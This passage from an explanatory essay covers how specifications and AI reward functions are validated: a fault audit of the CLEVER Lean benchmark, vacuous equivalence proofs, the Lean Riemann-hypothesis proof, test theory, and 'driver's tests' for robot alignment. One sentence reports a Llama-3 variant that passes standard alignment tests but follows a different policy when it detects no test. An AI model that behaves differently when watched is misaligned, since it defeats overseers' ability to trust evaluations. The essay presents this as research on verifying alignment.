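| "And" and "if…then" confused | 15 | Nothing satisfies the remainder specification at p = 0 |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Any area passes for a triangle with a nonzero side |
| Covers inputs for which no answer can qualify | 7 | A list must have length n even when n is negative |
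| Other peculiarities of Lean | 16 | For Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | A cipher shifts letters the wrong way, so it decrypts |
| A requirement missing or too many | 10 | A program may drop repeated items |
| A special case missing | 4 | The empty text has no required answer |

More than half of the faulty references contain mistakes in writing Lean, probably made by people who had the right idea. Some faults are harmless to a user who never supplies an empty text or divides by zero. Others, such as the reversed cipher, make the reference wrong for the whole task.

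CLEVER may also have more faults than specifications that people write to be read. It avoids the plainest wording so as not to give away the answer, and in entry 72 that choice caused the fault. But its tasks are tiny, and a specification for a real system has many more places where it can be wrong.

The audit also shows that proving a program correct against a specification reveals little about whether the specification is right. For 104 entries, Claude wrote a program and proved it correct against the reference specification, but 34 of those specifications were faulty. Some of those 34 programs may still do what the description asks, because a specification that is too loose accepts right answers as well as wrong ones. Claude's attempts at such proofs exposed 44 of the 81 faulty entries, and comparing specifications directly exposed most of the rest.

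### When the two readings are both reasonable

In the 13 entries with other readings, nobody made a mistake. The description in entry 30 is "only positive numbers in the list", which doesn't specify an order. The reference allows any order, while the agents' specifications require the original order, which the examples keep. Only a user could say whether the order matters to her.

Another task asks for a point at which a polynomial equals zero. The reference accepts a value that brings the polynomial within one millionth of zero, but the task description doesn't mention approximation. Every specification the agents wrote took the description literally and required exactly zero. The program has to return a fraction, and no fraction makes x³ + 2 equal zero, so the literal reading is impossible to satisfy for that polynomial.

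Sosso and colleagues tried to overcome this by asking Claude for all the admissible readings of each of the 105 entries still unmatched after its second run. Claude produced 290 specifications, but only 15, covering 11 entries, were equivalent to the reference. Listing the readings of a short English sentence is evidently hard even for a system that is good at writing specifications. Two authors can learn from a failed equivalence proof that they disagree, but they must ask the user who is right.

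### When equivalence proves nothing

A successful equivalence proof can also mislead, because two authors can make the same mistake. In entry 95, the reference checks whether the keys of a table are in lower or upper case, and a key made of digits wrongly passes both checks. GPT-5.4 wrote a specification with the same fault and correctly proved the two equivalent. It found the problem only in a later run, when it had test cases. Across all runs, three equivalence proofs passed because the new specification repeated the reference's mistake, and two because both specifications used the same faulty helper function.

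The value of a second specification depends on how independent its author is. People who learned from the same textbook, or AI systems that learned from the same code, may share habits. A model that had memorised the public CLEVER references would reproduce their faults and then prove that its specifications matched them perfectly. Sosso and colleagues use this point to defend their audit, arguing that memorisation could have hidden faults but would not have led the agents to report them.

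Two more proofs passed for a stranger reason. The theorem that CLEVER asks for has this form:

for every program f: f meets P on all inputs ↔ f meets Q on all inputs

where "↔" means that the two sides are both true or both false. Let P be the faulty remainder specification, and let Q be an absurd one: "0 < p, and the result is 7." No program meets P on all inputs, because p = 0 defeats every program. No program meets Q on all inputs either, for the same reason. Both sides are false for every f, so the theorem is true, and the checker will accept a proof that a specification of remainders is equivalent to a specification of the number 7. Any two specifications that nothing can satisfy are equivalent in this sense.

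Sosso and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to compare the specifications input by input:

for every program f and every input x: f meets P on x ↔ f meets Q on x

The absurd Q now fails, because for n = 3 and p = 5 one specification requires 3 and the other requires 7. But this version would still pass two remainder specifications that were both unsatisfiable at p = 0 and agreed everywhere else. The other remedy catches that case by requiring at least one actual program, with a proof that it meets each specification. No such program can exist if the specifications are unsatisfiable.

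AI systems can write the second specification cheaply. Claude's attempts at writing a specification or a program in the audit cost a median of 25 cents, and its attempts at a proof $1.17. The agents themselves judged that Claude had produced at least one valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks, and Sosso and colleagues inspected those judgements. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed reported less encouraging results on a larger problem. He had given people and AI agents the same task of designing search-and-rescue drones. The agents wrote well-formed documents, but they settled details too early, and their terms changed meaning. He called the results "specifictions". Unlike a function that finds the area of a triangle, a rescue drone doesn't have a nearly complete description before anyone starts to formalise it.

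People also have to understand the disagreements machines find. The CLEVER team evidently did, since it accepted faults that its own reviews had missed. Beginners may need more help. At the same seminar, Alcino Cunha reported on a large study of students learning Alloy, a specification language whose tools draw a picture of a counterexample when a specification is wrong. Neither counterexamples nor other hints improved what the students retained, and only pointing to the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance. Tools that show users edge cases before they approve a specification, like those in the Safeguarded AI programme, will have to deal with this.

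### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have to validate specifications too. A formal proof establishes a statement written in Lean, and someone has to check that it is the intended theorem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which he had made with Claude, the company's AI system. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely tied to the distribution of primes. Its zeros include −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all the others have real part ½.

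The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification lists four conditions. Machines settled three of them:

- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- It proves the intended Lean statement. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
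- The proof is valid according to several proof checkers, some of them written independently in other programming languages.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) includes logs of many of these checks, recorded as they ran, including the compilation of all 175,187 files in the release.

The remaining condition is that the Lean statement is the Riemann hypothesis. For this, the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had examined the statement carefully and had plenty of time to do so. The mathlib change *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series* had added it to the library years earlier "just for fun", so nobody had written it to suit this particular proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) then described it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and used the same framework to prove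 a classical theorem about primes.

A reader of the statement must also trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, which is longer and more technical. Here mathematics offers a kind of help that the authors of CLEVER did not have. The change that introduced the statement also proved two properties of Mathlib's ζ. It is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1, and wherever the real part of s is above 1 it equals the familiar sum

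1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

A standard theorem of complex analysis implies that only one function has both properties. So a mathematician who doubts the definition can read the two properties instead. If they hold, the function is ζ everywhere except possibly at s = 1, which the Lean statement leaves out. She then relies on terms such as "complex number" and "differentiable", which thousands of people have used in thousands of other proofs.

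Alpöge's release also proves versions of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* notes that the line about ζ comes from Mathlib, but three lines about L-functions were written for the release, so fewer people had examined them. It goes through the twenty-odd lines of the statements clause by clause and works out what each clause excludes. In two of the three L-function lines, using "less than" instead of "less than or equal" excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0.

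This way of reading, deleting or changing one clause at a time, would also work well on program specifications. A reader who deleted the height rule from the triangle specification would find that exactly the same programs still passed.

Proving a statement guards against claiming too much, but not against claiming too little. If the "less than" signs were "less than or equal", the statements would be false, because they would include zeros whose real part is not ½, and no valid proof could exist. But if the statement about ζ covered only zeros within a trillion of the real axis, it would be true but weaker, and a proof of it would pass every machine check. Readers of a formal theorem should therefore look hardest for places where it claims too little, just as readers of a specification for a proven program should look for places where it allows too much.

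### When reading is cheap

Supporters of formal proof often argue that people need to read only the specification, which is far shorter than the proof. Reading one line per second without stopping, a person would need more than six months for the 17 million lines of the Riemann hypothesis proof, but less than a minute for the twenty-odd lines of the statements. Understanding the statements takes longer, but a number theorist can do it in an afternoon. Anthropic reports that the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, while the theorem itself fits in one line about whole numbers.

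For small programs, the saving may disappear. The dataset's program for the area of a triangle is "0.5 × a × h", which is shorter and much easier to check than its specification. The dataset's longest reference specification has about 1,390 characters, and its longest program has about 940. Reading a specification that describes a computation step by step is in effect reading the program. Thakur and colleagues left out one task, computing the MD5 checksum, partly because it would have needed a specification of this kind.

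A short specification is also not enough by itself. CLEVER reports about 40 minutes of writing and review per specification, and half of the specifications were faulty. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis had three further advantages. Its terms had fixed meanings shared by all its readers, many experts read the same few lines over several years, and theorems linked the most complicated term to a simple description. Some software specifications come close. "The output is in ascending order and is a rearrangement of the input" is short, uses shared terms and covers sorting programs of any length, so many people reading it carefully over time can make faults very unlikely. The same should be true of a widely used communication standard or a rule that two programs never write to the same memory at once.

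It is much less true of an objective that someone writes for one system and changes next month, because few people will read it, and they won't have years to do so. An objective about the physical world can also look shorter than it is. The household robot's reward, rooms cleaned minus three times vases broken, is as short as the Riemann hypothesis, but the robot sees only camera images, so a full specification must define which images show a broken vase. Matthew Dwyer, another speaker at the Dagstuhl seminar, described how hard it is to write precise requirements for systems that work from raw images and other sensor data, and proposed using learned models to express parts of them. A learned model of "broken vase" may have millions of parameters, which nobody can read as a definition. There is also no theorem like the one for ζ to show that only one such model has the properties the owner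 cares about.

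## When finitely many tests can settle the matter

Mathematicians can trust a short description of the zeta function because a theorem shows that no other function fits it. Similar theorems exist for tests. If the right answer must belong to a restricted class of candidates, finitely many tests can rule out all but one, and passing them then proves that the remaining candidate is correct.

Suppose a user wants a program that squares numbers and receives one that doubles them. Both turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4, so a tester who tries only those inputs will miss the mistake. Any third number reveals it, such as 3, which should give 9 but gives 6. In general, two polynomials of degree at most d are identical if they agree at d + 1 different points. Their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, and it equals zero at all d + 1 points. Such a polynomial has at most d zeros unless it is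 zero everywhere, so the two polynomials must be identical. A tester who knows that a program computes some polynomial of degree at most 2 therefore needs only three correct answers, on different inputs, to prove that it squares every number.

Without a limit on a polynomial's degree, no finite number of tests is enough to identify it. A program that squares 0, 1 and 2 correctly may be computing x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2), which turns 3 into 15 instead of 9. Testing 3 as well rules out this formula, but multiplying the extra term by (x − 3) gives another formula that passes all four tests.

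### Choosing the examples

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes a teacher who picks examples that fit only one rule in a class of rules. These examples form a *teaching set* for that rule. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) defines the *teaching dimension* of the class as the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples.

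In a class of n rules, n − 1 examples are always enough, because the teacher can pick one input for each rival rule where that rule differs from the right one. Usually far fewer are needed. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the number of candidate programs, so squaring the number of candidates doubles this limit.

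However, some rules are much harder to confirm than others. Suppose a house has 100 vases, and the owner knows that her robot either spares them all or has a fault that makes it smash one particular vase. If it has a fault, a single test with the right vase is enough to identify it. But to confirm the rule she hopes for, that the robot spares every vase, she has to test all 100.

In some infinite classes, no rule has a finite teaching set. For example, if the robot's penalty b for a broken vase can be any number, a finite list of accepted and refused trades always leaves a range of possible values. If b has to be a whole number, two well-chosen trades are enough to identify it.

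### Reliable and valid tests

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Three years later, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a properly structured test can show their absence after all. Their theorem concerns a *criterion*, a rule for what counts as a thorough set of tests, such as "run every statement in the program at least once". Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarise the two properties that a criterion needs:

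- It is *reliable* if a program that passes one set of tests meeting the criterion passes every such set.
- It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some set of tests meeting the criterion reveals it.

If a program passes one set of tests that meets a reliable criterion, it passes every set that meets it. If the criterion is also valid, a program with an error would fail at least one of those sets. So when a criterion is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one set that meets it has no error.

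For the program that doubles numbers instead of squaring them, "run every statement" is not a reliable criterion, because testing either 2 or 3 runs every statement but only 3 reveals the error. The criterion "test 0 and 2 and nothing else" is reliable, since only one set of tests meets it, but it isn't valid. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that even testing every path through a program is usually not enough.

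*Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) uses a simpler definition, in which a set of tests is reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. A program that passes a reliable set is therefore correct. Howden proved that no mechanical procedure can produce such a set for every program. Every program does have a reliable set of just one test, which is any input on which it fails if the program is incorrect, and any input at all if it is correct. But choosing the test this way requires knowing whether the program is correct.

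Zhu and colleagues also report a related problem that Weyuker and Ostrand found in 1980. For any program, every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not reliable, some sets of tests that meet it pass and others fail, and a set that fails reveals an error, so the criterion is valid. But a tester who doesn't know what is wrong with the program cannot tell which of the two properties the criterion has. Researchers then turned from ideal criteria to usable approximations, such as planting artificial faults in a program and counting how many the tests detect. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the exact relationship between such measures and correctness was still unclear.

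### Machines with limited memory

Howden's result concerns all programs, so one way around it is to restrict the kind of program being tested. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, considered programs whose control structure works like a *finite-state machine*, which has a limited number of internal states and moves between them as inputs arrive. A turnstile is a simple example, with two states, locked and unlocked.

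Even here, the tester has to assume something about the machine, because a faulty machine can behave correctly for as many inputs as the longest test contains and go wrong on the next (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024, *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*). Testers therefore choose a *fault domain*, the class of faulty machines they are prepared to consider, and look for a set of tests that no machine in that class can pass.

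The traditional fault domain contains every machine with at most m states. If the correct machine has n states, the number of tests grows exponentially with m − n, so testing is practical only when m allows a few extra states. But each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states, and Vaandrager and Melse say there is usually no sensible way to justify a small limit for a machine whose internals nobody can inspect.

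They propose assuming instead that every state of the machine is within k inputs of a state that the tester already knows how to reach. The number of extra states can then be exponential in k. Two standard methods of generating tests are conclusive for this much larger class of machines, but three others can miss faults. In the simplest conclusive method, the tester brings the machine to each known state, tries every sequence of up to k + 1 inputs, and then runs further inputs that distinguish the states. For a turnstile that accepts only coins and pushes, there are 8 sequences of three inputs to try from each known state when k = 2, and about two million sequences of 21 inputs when k = 20. A turnstile that opens for free after ten coins in a row could pass the tests for k = 2. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the method to more general kinds of machine, again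 for an assumed fault domain.

### A driving test for robots

Brown and colleagues apply the same strategy to reward functions. They look for a short "driver's test" that a person can prepare once and give to any robot, and that only exactly aligned robots pass. A robot is exactly aligned if every policy that is best under its own reward function is also best under the person's.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable facts about each state. For the household robot, the features are rooms cleaned and vases broken, and the owner's weights are 1 and −3. For any plan, the tester can add up each feature's expected values over time, discounting later ones, to get a list of totals Φ. A robot with weights w′ then values the plan at w′ · Φ, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight.

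In each state, the tester compares the actions that are best for the owner with the actions that are worse for her. For each pair, she computes the totals that follow if the robot takes that action and then does what the owner would want. The robot has to satisfy

w′ · (Φ_best − Φ_worse) > 0

On the short day described earlier, the careful plan cleans four rooms and breaks no vases, while the hasty plan cleans six and breaks one. The totals differ by −2 rooms and −1 vase. For a robot with weights 1 and −b, the inequality becomes −2 + b > 0, so b must be more than 2.

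Each such inequality divides the possible weights into two *half-spaces*, one containing the weights that satisfy it and the other containing those that don't. The weights that satisfy all the inequalities lie where the satisfying half-spaces overlap, in a region shaped like a wedge or pyramid with its tip at zero. Brown and colleagues use this region to find members of what they call the *aligned reward set*, the set of reward functions that guarantee exact alignment.

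The strict ">" matters because with "≥" the region would include the reward function that is zero everywhere, which permits anything. Many of the inequalities are redundant, in the way that b > 2 makes b > 1 unnecessary. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, removes these, and the remaining list is often very short.

The shortcut can go wrong when the owner is indifferent between some of her best actions, a case the proof doesn't address. Suppose the robot can clean a room, which she values at 1, or go into the garden, where it can either wait or ring a bell. She values both at 0, so her own policy in the garden is to toss a coin. The test compares cleaning with going into the garden and tossing a coin. A robot that values cleaning at 1 and ringing at 1.5 expects only 0.75 from the coin toss, so it prefers cleaning and passes. But when it is free to choose, it goes into the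 garden and rings the bell without tossing a coin. The test would catch this robot if it compared her best plan with every worse plan, including the one that ends with the bell.

With that repair, an exact test is possible for four kinds of question. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.

| What the tester can ask for | How she uses the answers | Questions needed |
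|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | Checks the inequalities directly | 1 |
| The reward of any state | Solves linear equations for the weights | At most k |
| The long-run value of any state or action | Works back to the rewards, then to the weights | At most k(d + 1) |
| A preference between two courses of events | Treats each answer as one inequality | Depends on the task |

"Exact" here means only that no misaligned robot passes. Some aligned robots may fail, especially if the questions compare two bad plans that an aligned robot would never choose.

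Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only observe a robot's actions can never verify alignment exactly in a finite number of observations, even if there are finitely many states and actions. For example, a robot that chooses between a right action and a wrong one with equal probability will choose correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million tries. More observations make such a streak less likely, but never impossible. If the tester knew that the robot always did the same thing in the same state, she could check every state once, but that would be another assumption.

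### Two invented worlds

A robot that passes a test in one house might still fail in another. Brown and colleagues show that a tester with enough control over the robot's surroundings can test the robot for all houses at once, even when the reward is not a weighted sum of known features.

The owner's reward can be rescaled so that her favourite state is worth 1 and her least favourite is worth 0. The tester builds two artificial environments. In both, a robot in any state other than her favourite and least favourite can either stay there forever or gamble, moving permanently to the favourite with some probability and to the least favourite otherwise.

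Suppose the owner values a state at 0.6. A robot that shares her values should stay there in a test environment where the gamble from that state succeeds with probability 0.55, and should gamble in one where it succeeds with probability 0.65. If the robot does both, its value for the state, on the same scale, must be between 0.55 and 0.65. A robot that passes both tests for every state is guaranteed to lose at most ε of value in any environment with the same states and rewards, provided the margin (here 0.05) is at most ε(1 − γ)/2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a margin of 0.05 corresponds to ε = 1.

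The test has only two queries by the theorem's count, but each query requires the robot's entire policy in an environment. For a world with a million states, that means about two million answers. The tolerance also has to be above zero, because at exactly 0.6 the owner is indifferent and either answer would be right. The proof assumes that the robot is not indifferent between all states, since such a robot could give the right answers by chance.

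### How the tests performed

In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot must cross a small grid representing an island. The owner's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot whose reward depends only on these three kinds of square. The first is whether it would rather reach the goal than visit more land squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross land than water.

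In another experiment, on random grids with 50 misaligned robots generated for each, the tests based on weights and preferences caught every misaligned robot. Tests that covered only what the robot would do in selected states missed some, as the impossibility result predicts. The best of these was nearly always right but needed more questions.

A driving simulation was more realistic, because the test generator did not know the person's reward function and had to infer it from 10 to 100 preferences between pairs of trajectories. With simulated people, the best tests classified every robot correctly, as judged by a much longer test of over a thousand questions, and one of them used only six of the original 100 questions. The longer test was still a finite list, so the classifications were shown to be correct only relative to that list.

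With real human preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, the highest accuracy was 72%, on a set of robots chosen so that about half were aligned. The researchers decided which robots were truly aligned by watching one trajectory of each and judging whether it looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about how well the method works for ordinary drivers, but it shows how much harder the problem becomes when nobody can write down the right answer.

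### What the proofs assume

The exact test for the household robot depends on five assumptions:

- The robot is rational, so it always takes an action that is best under its own reward function.
- The owner and the robot use the same features, and she knows what they are.
- The reward is a weighted sum of those features.
- The robot answers truthfully.
- The owner knows her own reward function.

If the robot isn't rational, its answers may not predict its later behaviour. A robot with b = 3 that plans badly could answer every question correctly and still drive into a shelf.

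Brown and colleagues call the weighted sum their biggest assumption, and defend it by noting that features can be as complex as necessary. A neural network could learn them from camera images, leaving only the last step as a weighted sum. This makes the form of the reward easier to accept, but makes it harder to establish that the robot and its owner share the same features. If the robot's "broken vase" feature responds only to shards on the floor, the robot isn't penalised for breaking a vase and sweeping it under the sofa. The two would agree on every question about weights but mean different things by "broken vase". The researchers point to methods for robots to notice missing features and ask about them, which helps when a person's behaviour reveals the difference.

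It is a strong assumption that a system will answer truthfully if it can recognise a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of the language model Llama-3 that standard tests could not distinguish from an aligned model, although it followed a different policy when there were no signs of a test.

The last assumption limits what the test can establish. If the owner can write down her true reward function, her intent has already been specified, and the test only verifies that a robot matches it. This is still useful when another company built the robot. To test whether the specification itself is right, the owner compares the choices it implies with the choices she would make. The mathematics of the inequalities stays the same. She no longer needs to know her b, only which of two outcomes she prefers, but the test is conclusive only to the extent that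 those preferences come from one fixed formula.

### The robot's three options

Suppose the owner offers her robot three plans and asks it to rank them. Plan A cleans one room and breaks no vases, plan B cleans three rooms and breaks one vase, and plan C cleans five rooms and breaks one vase. A robot with penalty b values them at 1, 3 − b and 5 − b.

The owner, whose b is 3, values plans A, B and C at 1, 0 and 2, so she ranks C first, A second and B third. If the robot gives the same ranking, then 5 − b > 1 and 1 > 3 − b, so, given the assumptions, its b must lie between 2 and 4. If A, B and C are the only plans the robot will ever have, the test is exact, because every b between 2 and 4 gives the same ranking.

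A robot with b = 3.75 passes, since it values the plans at 1, −0.75 and 1.25. Now suppose plans B and C are no longer possible, but a new plan D would clean eight rooms and break two vases. The owner values D at 8 − 6 = 2 and would choose it over A. The robot values D at 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, so it chooses A, which is worth 1 less to her.

| Plan | Rooms | Vases | Worth to the owner (b = 3) | Worth to the robot (b = 3.75) |
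|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Asking the robot to choose between D and A would have caught this, because choosing D requires b to be less than 3.5. If the owner knows the size of her house, she can do better than adding plans as they occur to her. Suppose that no two plans will differ by more than ten rooms or three vases, and that every plan's outcome is certain. The robot's choice between two plans then depends only on whether b is above or below a fraction such as 5/2 or 10/3, with at most 10 on top and at most 3 below. The closest such fractions to 3 on either side are 8/3 and 10/3. If the robot strictly prefers keeping three vases to cleaning eight extra rooms, and strictly prefers cleaning ten extra rooms to keeping three vases, its b lies between those fractions, and these two answers are enough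 to prove that it will always choose as she would.

The proof doesn't extend to other houses. A robot with b = 2.7 answers both questions correctly, but in a larger house it would break six vases to clean 17 extra rooms. That would gain it 0.8 by its own reward function and lose the owner 1.

### From one house to many

Later research has dealt mostly with this problem and with how much testing certainty requires. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited, perfect feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. For example, in a house without vases, no two plans differ in the number of vases broken, so no question about that house reveals anything about b.

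Their remedy concerns teaching a robot rather than testing it. A teacher who knows the true weights first picks the environments that add the most new inequalities, then picks questions within them. They tried this in two families of simple grid worlds, with 50 layouts in each, and held back ten layouts to test how well the learned rewards carried over. Robots taught this way lost no value on the held-back layouts in one family and almost none in the other. Robots taught with the same number of questions, spread at random over the layouts, lost more. The method needed about 4 to 12 layouts on average, depending on the family and the kind of feedback. But the held-back layouts came from the same generator as the others, and every reward was a weighted sum of features that the teacher knew.

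Other methods give up exactness so that they can rely on weaker assumptions. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations by calculating a high-confidence limit on its likely loss. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes choosing questions to distinguish reward functions only when they rank outcomes differently, since distinguishing two that always agree would waste questions.

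People who write rewards by hand can also use a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which compares a person's ranking of outcomes with a reward function's ranking. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a formula for finite lists of preferences. On plans A, B and C, the robot with b = 3.75 scores a perfect 1. Adding plan D lowers its score to about 0.55, because the robot reverses the owner's preference between A and D and breaks her tie between C and D. How much a perfect score on a finite list establishes about other outcomes therefore depends on the assumptions that connect them to the list.

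### Testing the assumption

In all these cases, the tests establish a few facts and the assumption extends them to every other case. Three correct squares prove nothing about a fourth unless something limits the degree, and we can't infer anything about the attic from a robot's ranking of three plans unless the same b applies there. So the owner would like to test the assumption too.

She can sometimes refute her assumption about the form of the robot's rule. If the robot agrees to break one vase for four rooms, its b is at most 4. If it then refuses to break two vases for nine rooms, its b is at least 4.5. No single b fits both answers, so the rule doesn't have the form she assumed. But consistent answers don't confirm the form. A robot that ignores attic vases will answer consistently until a question involves the attic. To be sure of covering every such exception with finitely many questions,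 she would have to assume some limit on what the exceptions can be.

In *Sub-Constant Error Low Degree Test of Almost-Linear Size*, Moshkovitz and Raz study tests of whether a function agrees with a polynomial of limited degree. These tests make very few random queries, sometimes only one to the function and one to a table of supporting answers. Passing such a test shows only that the function probably agrees with such a polynomial on many inputs. If a program squared every number correctly except one, the test would almost always miss the exception.

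A more conclusive method is to read the program. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, give the example of a program that reverses a list and should preserve its length. From the program's text, a mechanical procedure derives a simpler function from input length to output length. The procedure then uses the way this function calls itself to place it in a class where any two functions that agree on 0, 1, 2 and 3 agree on every input. Testing the program on four lists, of lengths 0 to 3, therefore proves that it preserves the length of every list.

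Here a proof about the code establishes the restriction on the candidates, so nobody has to take it on trust. But the method works only for programs with a simple enough structure, and only for simple properties. A program that returned the list without reversing it would also preserve its length.

Engineers can also build a system so that the assumption holds. If the robot's software computes its reward with the single line "rooms − b × vases", a reader can confirm the form and find b from that line, without asking the robot to rank any plans. But if a neural network counts the broken vases, a reader can't tell from the code whether it counts them as she would.

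## What human choices leave undetermined

A test of a robot's reward function is easiest to build when the owner can write down her own reward function. Usually she can't, so researchers try to infer it from people's choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In another method, which AI companies use to train chatbots, people compare two pieces of behaviour and say which is better.

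Economists estimate preferences from choices over time in much the same way. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that, in each, several reward functions can explain the same choices. More data reduces errors due to chance, but it does not remove this ambiguity. To see what remains undetermined, suppose the learner (the program that infers the reward function) has unlimited data.

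### When ambiguity does no harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much stays unknown in that case and when it matters. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward function R would produce, such as her complete behaviour in one house. Reward functions with the same f(R) form a group, and no amount of this data can show which member of the group is hers. This is called *partial identifiability*. Let g(R) be whatever the learner needs to compute, such as the best policies for a robot. The data are sufficient if, for every pair of reward functions,

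f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Any two reward functions that fit the same data must also lead to the same result. For example, this holds when every penalty b for a broken vase that fits the owner's choices leads to the same decisions in her house.

Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Recommending better routes doesn't require determining whether drivers avoid a hill to save fuel or because it frightens them.

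### Potential shaping

The best-known harmless change to a reward function is *potential shaping*. Give each state any number Φ, with 0 for states in which the run has ended, and change the reward for every step to

R′ = R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

Suppose the household robot starts in the hall and γ is 0.9. It can dust the hall and stop, or go to the kitchen, clean it and stop. Let Φ be 2 in the hall, 10 in the kitchen and 0 once the robot has stopped.

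| Step | Owner's reward | Added by shaping | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from the hall to the kitchen | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Clean the kitchen and stop | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
| Dust the hall and stop | 0.5 | 0 − 2 = −2 | −1.5 |

The kitchen plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 to the owner and 7 + 0.9 × (−9) = −1.1 under the shaped reward. For dusting the hall, the values are 0.5 and −1.5. Both totals fall by 2, so the kitchen plan stays ahead by 0.4. Shaping adds 0.9 × 10 when the robot enters the kitchen and subtracts 10 one step later. These cancel because a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much. That leaves only the 2 subtracted for the starting state, which is the same for every plan that starts in the hall.

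The shaped reward function has the same best policies as the owner's, so a person who held it would behave as she does, even though someone who read it might think that she hated clean kitchens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem that, when people's choices are slightly random, their behaviour alone identifies a reward function only up to a potential of this kind.

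Researchers often remove this freedom by assumption. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many reward functions fit the same preference data, but only one does if the reward of a reference action is already known. For instance, if we know that waiting is worth 0 in every room, we can rule out the shaped reward above, since it gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each step the robot waits in the kitchen. But we can't infer the value of waiting from the owner's behaviour, so somebody has to supply it.

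### Demonstrations and comparisons

Skalse and colleagues compared many kinds of data in this way. Four of them show the pattern:

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Slightly random behaviour in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results |
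| Slightly random comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ in all starting states, and rewards for steps that no run can reach |
| Slightly random comparisons of parts of runs | Rewards for impossible steps |

"Slightly random" here has an exact meaning. In the usual model of comparisons, a person picks option 1 over option 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where G₁ and G₂ are the totals she assigns to the options and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. She makes more mistakes when the options are close.

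We can infer the owner's b from how often she makes these mistakes. On the short day, the careful plan is worth 4 to her and the hasty plan 3, so with β = 1 she picks the careful plan 73% of the time. If her b were 4 instead of 3, the hasty plan would be worth only 2, and she would pick the careful plan 88% of the time. If she never made mistakes, she would pick the careful plan every time in both cases, so these choices would not distinguish the two values of b.

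Even if a person makes no mistakes when comparing outcomes, her choices may reveal only how she ranks them, not how strongly she prefers one to another. Suppose a robot vacuuming under a shelf has a one in ten chance of breaking the vase on it. The owner ranks a clean room with the vase intact first, no cleaning second, and a clean room with a broken vase last. If she values these at 1, 0 and −2, vacuuming is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 on average, so she prefers it to no cleaning. If she values the last outcome at −20 instead, vacuuming is worth −1.1, and she prefers no cleaning. Her ranking of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. Asking her to compare gambles as well would distinguish them.

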